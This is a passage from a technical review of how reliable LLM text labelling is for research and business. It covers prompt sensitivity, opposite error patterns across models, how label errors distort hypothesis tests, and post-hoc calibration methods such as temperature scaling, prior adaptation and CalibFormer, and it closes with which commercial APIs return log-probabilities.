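With the original prompt, a researcher using the 70B model would have reported that technical advances receive roughly a third fewer citations. A researcher using the 8B model would have found no significant difference with the original prompt, but a significant one when the options were given different letters. Across all 15 comparisons between the original prompt and a changed one, the result crossed the usual 5% significance threshold in five, none of which involved the 405B model.

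The reversed question had the largest effects, but it is also harder, because the model has to work out which pair of contributions a paper does not make. Changing the letters is a fairer test of stability. The comparisons also don't show which estimate is closest to the truth, because they checked the models' labels against each other and not against the experts' labels.

Li also proposes a reliability score for individual texts. It asks the model separately whether each category applies, rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, and measures how far they are from an even split:

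R = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / (1/K))

With three categories, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give an R of about 0.7, which Li counts as high reliability. R is a sensible measure only if confidence is a good guide to reliability, and an overconfident model would get high scores on its mistakes too. The 405B model had its highest median score, 0.82, on interesting hypotheses, the category with the most flips. The score did reflect some of this instability, since 16% of the papers in that category scored low, compared with 4% of the new findings.

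### Three models with opposite errors

Different models can also make different kinds of errors on the same task. *Two Wrongs, No Right*, a 2026 audit, tested the instruct models Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5, each with about 7 billion parameters, on six tweet classification tasks. Zephyr avoided harmful labels, missing 72.9% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagging only 3.1% of the others. Mistral and Qwen2.5 overused harmful labels, and Mistral labelled 60.4% of the harmless tweets in the hate speech test as hateful.

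These error rates would badly distort an estimate of how common offensive or hateful tweets are. If 30% of a sample were offensive, a model with Zephyr's error rates would label about 10% of the sample offensive. If 10% of a sample were hateful, a model with Mistral's false alarm rate would label at least 54% of it hateful.

All three models labelled too many tweets neutral on abortion and underestimated the share opposing it by 24 to 40 percentage points. Because the models erred in the same direction, comparing them could have given false reassurance about abortion, although it would have exposed the errors on offensive language. The audit also tried four kinds of prompt, including one that stressed safety and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. None worked for every model, and the safety prompt sometimes made the errors on abortion worse.

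*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) argues that choosing a model means choosing a particular set of errors. It gives the example of a study that uses a model to find side effects in patients' records. The estimate of a drug's risk is reliable only if the model misses side effects equally often in patients who took the drug and in those who didn't. An overall accuracy score can't show whether it does.

### Wrong conclusions in 2,361 hypothesis tests

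*Large Language Model Hacking*, by Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), is the largest attempt to measure the damage. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science and had 18 models label the texts, using five to seven prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test once with human labels and once with each set of model labels. They counted a model's conclusion as wrong when it differed from the one based on human labels.

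The table shows some of the results. The overall risk is half the sum of the other three columns, so it gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a significant difference in the human labels.

| Source of labels | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
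| Llama-3.1-70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

Better models missed far fewer real differences between groups, but they found false ones just as often. GPT-4o found a false difference in 26.3% of cases, about the same as a model with one billion parameters, while random labels produced one in only 8%. Random errors rarely create a difference between groups, so most of the false differences must come from errors that are more common in one group than in the other. The choice of hypotheses may have contributed, since about half of them compared texts that contain a certain keyword, such as "Trump", with texts that don't, and the keyword itself may influence the model's label.

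Good accuracy gave limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, Baumann and colleagues found a 50% risk of a wrong conclusion despite an F1 of 93%. Even when a model correctly found a difference, the estimated size of that difference was usually wrong. For GPT-4o, the average error was about 40% of the true size.

Baumann and colleagues define a wrong conclusion in a way that makes some of these numbers look worse than they are. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.049 and the model's labels give 0.051, the conclusion counts as wrong although the two results are nearly identical. False differences were most common for hypotheses close to the 0.05 threshold, at almost 70%. But the risk also stayed high far from the threshold, so the definition can't explain most of it. The researchers also removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, which probably made the tasks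 easier than real research. On the other hand, all 18 models are now outdated, and current ones may do better.

A dishonest researcher could exploit this variation. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. That figure comes from choosing among at least 90 combinations per task, including weak models, although Baumann and colleagues write that a handful of paraphrases is enough. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 69.7%.

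They also report that the type of prompt hardly affects the risk. In a statistical model of what predicts wrong conclusions, the prompt's use of examples and level of detail accounted for about 0.1% of the explained variance. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the analysis explained only 15% of the total variance and did not include the exact wording as a factor. It also counted accuracy separately, so if a prompt reduced the risk by making the labels more accurate, the analysis would attribute that reduction to accuracy rather than to the prompt.

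Human labels were the best protection against false differences. With only 100 human labels and no model labels, the rate of false differences was about 10%. Adding uncorrected model labels raised it to between 30% and 40%. Using a human-labeled sample to correct the estimate statistically also reduced false differences, but it increased the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. The better choice depends on which mistake would do more harm.

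### Detailed instructions and smaller effects

In other experiments, the prompt had a much smaller effect. In *Much Ado about Prompting* (August 2026), Çelebi and Penczynski tested whether a codebook written for human annotators works as a prompt. The texts were messages that players wrote in economics experiments. One task was to spot promises, and two others were to judge how many steps ahead a player was thinking, one in a voting game and one in coordination games. They compared a one-line description of the categories with the full codebook, which defines each category and explains the game, and then added the codebook's worked examples.

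The table gives accuracy in per cent for the best and the smallest of their four models.

| Task | Model | One line | Full codebook | Codebook and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises | GPT 5.4 | 73.2 | 74.2 | 88.2 |
| Promises | Qwen 3.5 9B | 64.1 | 63.3 | 78.5 |
| Thinking ahead, voting | GPT 5.4 | 47.4 | 81.3 | 84.0 |
| Thinking ahead, voting | Qwen 3.5 9B | 53.1 | 70.8 | 82.8 |
| Thinking ahead, coordination | GPT 5.4 | 49.6 | 81.0 | 81.7 |
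| Thinking ahead, coordination | Qwen 3.5 9B | 38.8 | 64.4 | 68.2 |

What the prompt explained mattered a great deal, but how it looked mattered little once the explanation was complete. Çelebi and Penczynski changed the headings, bullet points and layout in four ways. With the one-line description, this significantly changed accuracy in 12 of 48 comparisons, half of them with the small Qwen model. With the full codebook, it did so in only two of 48. Translating the codebook into Turkish or German and back changed accuracy by less than one point when the prompt contained no examples. (They report 82–88% agreement with human annotators across the four models, but only GPT 5.4 reached that range on all three tasks.)

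These results support Pecher and colleagues' view that vague prompts cause much of the reported instability, and they extend it to newer models and much longer instructions. They also suggest that Barrie and colleagues may have found low scores on some tasks because the prompts gave the model too little information.

However, Çelebi and Penczynski used McNemar's test, which can't show that individual labels stayed the same. If a new layout corrects 25 labels and spoils 25 others, the test will show no effect, although 50 labels have changed. They also required a p-value below 0.001, so on the smallest dataset, with 493 messages, a prompt that changed 40 labels would have counted as significant only if it changed accuracy by more than four percentage points.

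The researchers describe their material as a best case. The players wrote about a game with fixed rules, and the codebooks rest on formal theory. The accuracy figures also leave out every message that the two human annotators disagreed on. Tweets and political speeches are more varied, and their codebooks are often closer to the one-line version.

McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, ran six open models on four political text classification tasks, including the tone of economic news and the topics of parliamentary speeches. They added to the prompt either a persona, telling the model it was an expert political scientist, or a request to reason step by step. Averaged over the models, each addition barely changed F1.

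That average combines large changes in both directions. The persona lowered Llama 3.1's F1 from 0.57 to 0.23 on a task about how distant climate change seems in a speech, while asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.64. On economic news, the same request lowered DeepSeek R1's F1 from 0.71 to 0.47. Someone who tested only one of these models could conclude that a prompting technique is very effective or that it is useless.

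The fall to 0.23 probably reflects many answers that the software couldn't read, not just a change in judgement. Given the mix of labels in that task, a program that always gave the most common answer would score about 0.42. McLaren and colleagues also ran the models at temperatures from 0.6 to 1.0, so chance may have contributed to smaller differences.

Choosing the right model mattered more on average. The best and worst models differed by over 0.15 in F1, and a different model came first on each task. Worked examples raised DeepSeek R1 from 0.39 to 0.68 on the climate task but lowered the average scores of GPT OSS and Qwen 3, the two best models without examples. McLaren and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models on a few hundred human-labelled texts before changing the prompt, and keeping separate texts for the final test.

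### Instruct models without their base versions

None of these moderation and annotation studies compares a base model with its instruct version. Liu and colleagues tested only finished guard models, and Baumann and colleagues used the instruct version of every model. Li, the 2026 audit, Barrie and colleagues, Çelebi and Penczynski, and McLaren and colleagues also tested only models that already had instruction tuning or similar training. Their results show what can go wrong when people use such models, but they can't show that instruction tuning causes these faults.

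The studies that do make the comparison, such as those by Reif and Schwartz, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, and Ganesh and colleagues, measured bias, confidence or accuracy, not the effect on research conclusions. Some of their results can still be converted into prevalence estimates. In the reading questions that Bhatt and Ivanova used, each of the two answers was correct half the time. A researcher who estimated prevalence with Llama 3.1 8B would have overestimated the share of the answer the model chose more often by 41 percentage points with the base version and 13 with the instruct version.

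A company that relies on a confidence threshold can be better off with the base model. On MMLU, instruction tuning made one model more accurate but also more overconfident, so a threshold chosen for the base model would let through more of the instruction-tuned model's errors than expected.

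## Correcting a classifier's probabilities after training

Post-hoc calibration can correct an overconfident classifier's probabilities without retraining the model. A company fits a small formula on messages whose true labels it knows, then uses the formula to convert the model's probabilities. This takes almost no computation, but the simplest version corrects only one kind of fault, and most versions need the label probabilities, which some leading commercial models don't return.

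### One temperature for every message

Temperature scaling divides every score *z* by the same number *T* before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose a model gives "complaint" a score of 3 and "praise" a score of 0, which makes it 95% confident in "complaint". With *T* = 2, the scores become 1.5 and 0, and the confidence falls to 82%, but the label stays the same. Values of *T* below 1 raise confidence. The company chooses the *T* that gives the lowest NLL on labelled messages that were not in the training data.

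Temperature scaling can't correct a wrong label, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number never changes their order. It also can't correct errors in confidence that differ by class. Suppose the model labels 100 messages "complaint" and 100 "praise", all with 95% confidence, and gets 80 of the first group and 99 of the second right. The best temperature is about 1.4, which lowers the confidence to 89.5% for both labels. This matches the overall accuracy, but the confidence is still 9.5 points too high for "complaint" and is now 9.5 points too low for "praise".

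### A scale and a shift for each label

An affine correction multiplies each label's log-probability by a scale *a* and adds a shift *b*, then applies the softmax again:

new score of label k = aₖ × ln pₖ + bₖ

In the example, leaving both scales at 1 and giving "complaint" a shift of −1.6 corrects both groups. Confidence in "complaint" falls from 95% to 80%, and confidence in "praise" rises from 95% to 99%. This correction can also change labels. If "complaint" is one point ahead of "praise" for a message, the shift puts it 0.6 points behind, and the label becomes "praise".

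More flexible methods need more data because they fit more parameters. For a task with 77 labels, temperature scaling fits one parameter, a shared scale with a separate shift for each label fits 78, and a separate scale and shift for each label fits 154. Contextual calibration and batch calibration, which correct label bias, change only the shifts.

### Why the raw probabilities were poor

In *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026) compared these corrections with fine-tuning when labels are scarce. They used the instruct versions of Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 7B on five datasets, with between 32 and 2,464 labelled texts. Their main measure, relative NLL, divides the model's NLL by that of a classifier that ignores the text and uses each label's share of the data as its probability. A model with a relative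 NLL of 1 does no better than that classifier.

The table shows the median relative NLL for Llama. In cells with two figures, the first is for the smaller number of labelled texts and the second for the larger. "Scale and shifts" means one scale shared by all labels and a separate shift for each, without fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Classes | Labelled texts | Unchanged model | Scale and shifts | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, then temperature |
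|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 2 | 32 / 512 | 0.80 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 1.00 / 0.68 | 0.60 / 0.33 |
| AG News (news topics) | 4 | 32 / 512 | 1.49 | 0.57 / 0.55 | 0.46 / 0.35 | 0.30 / 0.20 |
| DBPedia (topics) | 14 | 56 / 896 | 2.01 | 0.38 / 0.34 | 0.06 / 0.02 | 0.06 / 0.02 |
| 20 Newsgroups (topics) | 20 | 80 / 1,280 | 1.09 | 0.57 / 0.53 | 0.88 / 0.57 | 0.51 / 0.34 |
| Banking77 (customers' intents) | 77 | 154 / 2,464 | 2.24 | 0.60 / 0.48 | 1.05 / 0.13 | 0.50 / 0.11 |

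The uncorrected model's probabilities were worse than using each label's frequency as its probability on every dataset except SST-2, although its predicted labels were better than always choosing the most common one. Estienne and colleagues attribute much of this to a mismatch between the labels the model favours and those common in the data. The evidence is that temperature scaling helped much less than corrections that include shifts.

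The prompts probably contributed to the mismatch. The SST-2 prompt named both labels, but the others only requested the category or intent, so the model had no information about how the experimenters had named the classes. The scoring also favoured short label names over ones like "Balance not updated after cheque or cash deposit". Listing the labels in the prompt might have given much better probabilities before any correction.

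### Better labels, overfitted probabilities

Fine-tuning Llama with LoRA on 154 labelled texts raised its accuracy on Banking77's 77 intents from about 13% to 55%. But its relative NLL after fine-tuning was 1.05, which means its probabilities were slightly worse than the label shares alone. On SST-2, fine-tuning on 32 labelled texts cut errors by two thirds but raised relative NLL from 0.80 to 1.00.

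Overfitting made the model too confident about new texts. Stopping training early improved the probabilities but usually made the labels less accurate. On Banking77, it lowered relative NLL from 1.05 to 0.73 but raised the error rate from about 45% to 52%. Label smoothing also helped, but the best amount differed between datasets.

Temperature scaling after fine-tuning avoids this trade-off, but it needs labelled texts that the model hasn't seen. On its own training texts, a fine-tuned model already looks well calibrated, so the fitted temperature would be close to 1. Setting texts aside permanently would waste scarce labels. Estienne and colleagues therefore train twice:

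1. Fine-tune the model on 70% of the labelled texts.
2. Fit the temperature on the other 30%.
3. Fine-tune the original model again, this time on all the texts.
4. Apply the temperature from step 2 to the new model.

The procedure assumes that both fine-tuned models are about equally overconfident, and the results suggest that this is close enough to true in most cases. On Banking77 with 154 texts, relative NLL fell from 1.05 to 0.50, with the same labels. After fine-tuning, a single temperature worked better than corrections with shifts, which suggests that fine-tuning had already removed most of the label bias.

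Estienne and colleagues write that this combination gave the best results for Qwen on every dataset, at every size and on both measures, but their figures contain an exception. On SST-2 with 32 labelled texts, the unchanged Qwen model had a relative NLL of 0.32. Fine-tuning raised it to 0.45, and adding the temperature raised it to 0.53. A likely reason is that the temperature was fitted on only about ten texts (30% of 32). A model that is right 95% of the time gets all ten right in about 60% of samples. When it does, NLL on those texts keeps falling as confidence rises, so the fitted temperature makes the model more confident.

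Good calibration again didn't guarantee more useful probabilities. The scale-and-shifts correction gave almost perfectly calibrated probabilities on all five datasets, but fine-tuning with early stopping usually had a lower NLL when labels were plentiful, because its probabilities separated the classes better.

### Class frequencies and unlabelled messages

A company with no labelled messages can still correct the shifts if it knows roughly how common each class is. Estienne, Ferrer and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models*, average the model's probabilities over unlabelled texts to find out how often it tends to predict each label. They then replace that tendency with the expected frequency:

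adjusted p(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) × expected frequency of y / average p(y)

The symbol ∝ means the results must still be rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose that, across a shop's messages, the model assigns average probabilities of 0.70 to "complaint" and 0.30 to "praise", and that it assigns a new message a 0.60 probability of being a complaint.

| Expected share of complaints | Adjusted probability of "complaint" | Label |
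|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.39 | Praise |
| 90% | 0.85 | Complaint |

Batch calibration would treat both shops like the first. Prior adaptation can use the real class frequencies, which a shop might know from last year's records.

It may seem surprising that no labelled texts are needed. When the scale stays at 1, the shifts with the lowest NLL on labelled data are those that satisfy

average adjusted p(y) = share of texts with label y

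for every label. The individual labels affect the solution only through their totals, so the totals are enough. A single adjustment by the formula above satisfies this condition only approximately. Repeating the adjustment until the averages match gives the exact solution, but in the experiments both versions performed about equally well.

The tests used GPT-2 XL, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters that is now very old, and up to 600 unlabelled texts. On three of four datasets, ten texts were enough to reduce errors. The exception was DBPedia, where the team estimated the frequencies of 14 classes from the same small sample. With fewer than 80 texts, the correction increased errors, and assuming equal frequencies worked better than estimating them. On TREC, where the classes range from 2% to 28% of the questions, good frequency estimates helped.

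An affine correction fitted on 600 labelled texts consistently did better than prior adaptation, especially in negative log-likelihood. This is expected, because prior adaptation only shifts the scores, while an affine correction can also rescale them.

### A calibrator trained on other tasks

The corrections described so far must be refitted for each model and task. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, released in October 2026, describes a small network called CalibFormer that needs no further training. It requires a prompt with labelled examples, which serve as a small test of the model. If the model was 95% confident about each of eight examples but got three wrong, there is little reason to trust its 95% confidence on the next message.

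For each example and then for the new text, CalibFormer receives five numbers:

- the highest label probability;
- the second highest label probability;
- whether the model's label for the previous example was right;
- the probability the model gave to that example's true label;
- the squared error of that probability.

CalibFormer uses this sequence to estimate the probability that the model's label for the new text is right. It then searches for the temperature that gives the label this confidence, so it never changes a label.

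The team trained it on the predictions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b on ten classification tasks. They tested it on eight other tasks, including toxic comments, medical exam questions and the voice-assistant requests in MASSIVE, and on four other models. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on only four of the eight tasks. The table shows average ECE and Brier score with randomly chosen examples. The ECE is a smoothed version without bins, and the Brier score sums the errors over all classes.

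| Model | Uncorrected: ECE / Brier | Temperature fitted on the examples | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.257 / 0.646 | 0.091 / 0.574 | 0.072 / 0.560 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.209 / 0.406 | 0.075 / 0.371 | 0.055 / 0.356 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.102 / 0.308 | 0.075 / 0.322 | 0.049 / 0.298 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.122 / 0.246 | 0.067 / 0.254 | 0.045 / 0.223 |

CalibFormer had the best averages for all four models. Fitting a temperature on the few examples in the prompt achieved most of the reduction in ECE, but it worsened the Brier score of the two models that were initially better calibrated.

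Most of CalibFormer's benefit seems to come from training on many tasks rather than from the design of its network. In a further test with 5 to 15 examples, the three open models had an average ECE of 0.181 without correction. CalibFormer lowered this to 0.054, and a simple logistic regression trained on summaries of the same data lowered it to 0.057.

CalibFormer did worse than a fitted temperature in a few cases, such as Phi-4-mini's decisions about when to call a tool (0.131 against 0.114). It can also worsen the calibration of a model that is already well calibrated. When the examples were chosen for their similarity to the new text, it raised Qwen3.5-9B's ECE from 0.043 to 0.063 on a set of product reviews.

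Correcting the probabilities also cannot make up for a poor classifier. Phi-4-mini chose the right one of 15 labels for only 26% of the texts from WildGuard, a collection of prompts for safety testing. CalibFormer cut the model's ECE on these texts from 0.465 to 0.093, but the Brier score was still 0.892. Giving all 15 labels the same probability would score 0.933, so the corrected probabilities were only slightly more informative than a uniform guess.

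### Labels needed, and messages that change

The table gives the amounts of data in these experiments, which are not necessarily the minimum.

| Method | Labelled texts | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling after fine-tuning | About 10 to 740, as part of the fine-tuning data | – |
| One scale and a shift per label | 32 to 2,464 | – |
| Prior adaptation | None | About 10 to 600 unlabelled texts and the class frequencies |
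| CalibFormer | Usually 5 to 15, in the prompt | The trained calibrator |

For temperature scaling, the number of mistakes in the labelled set matters as much as its size. A classifier that is right 95% of the time makes about ten mistakes on 200 texts, which gives a much safer estimate of the temperature than the ten texts in the SST-2 experiment. Extra labels improved the scale-and-shifts correction little on most datasets, so a company with hundreds of labels should also fine-tune the model.

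All these corrections depend on new messages resembling the ones used to fit them. Estienne and colleagues limit their conclusions to cases where the prompt and the kind of text stay the same, and expect worse probabilities when either changes. Liu and colleagues' tests of guard models support this, since a temperature fitted on one dataset did little to improve probabilities on the others.

A change in class frequencies is the easiest to correct. Suppose complaints and praise were equally common when a shop fitted its correction, and a postal strike then raises complaints to 90% of messages. If the complaints read much as before, the odds of "complaint" should be nine times as high for every message, so a probability of 0.80 becomes 0.97. The shop can make this change by updating only the shifts in its correction.

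If customers start writing about a new product or in another language, the shop needs to label new messages. It can check for such changes by labelling a random sample from time to time. Of 100 messages with a confidence of 0.90, about 90 should be classified correctly. Chance typically shifts that number by about three, so a fall to 80 would be a clear warning. With CalibFormer, the shop could replace the examples in its prompt with recent ones, but the published tests didn't cover this use on changing data.

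### Models that don't return probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all its token probabilities, but users of commercial models can read only those the provider returns. In November 2026, OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* still listed an option to return log-probabilities for up to 20 alternatives per token, though it says that support for settings varies by model. On the company's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message for GPT-5 models, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." Another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, describes a developer who wanted confidence scores for classification labels and could get log-probabilities from both models with reasoning switched off, but not when also enforcing a JSON format.

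According to OpenAI's guide to its newer models, users can switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If the restriction on reasoning models still applies, the last two return no label probabilities.

Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface ignores requests for log-probabilities, according to the company's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*). Users in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later reported that requests for them to Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had begun to fail, in one case for a classifier. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the user J_Kvt reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them but 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash didn't. Google could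 restore the feature.

Label probabilities would be less useful for a reasoning model. Once its reasoning ends in the label "complaint", the model gives that label a probability close to 1, even if the message was ambiguous.

Repeated sampling, which Nakkiran and colleagues used to measure confidence, avoids both problems, but 20 replies per message give only rough estimates. If 16 of them are "complaint", the estimated probability is 0.80, with a standard error of 0.09. A sample this small also can't distinguish well between high probabilities. Twenty identical replies occur 82% of the time if the true probability is 0.99, but also 12% of the time if it is 0.90.

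The shares estimate the model's own probabilities, so they are overconfident when it is and need correcting too. The simplest correction uses labelled messages. If a shop tests the model on 400 labelled messages and 270 of its 300 unanimous answers are right, the shop should treat a unanimous answer as 90% certain, not 100%. CalibFormer also worked with shares from 20 samples in a test on Phi-4-mini, and was more robust to noise in the shares than temperature scaling.

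The main drawback is cost. The newer OpenAI models reject requests for several replies at once, so collecting 20 samples for each of 10,000 messages takes 200,000 requests. CalibFormer also needs samples for every example in the prompt, although a shop that keeps the same examples in the same order could collect those samples once and reuse them. A shop that already pays for 20 requests per message can vary the wording between requests, as in self-ensembling.
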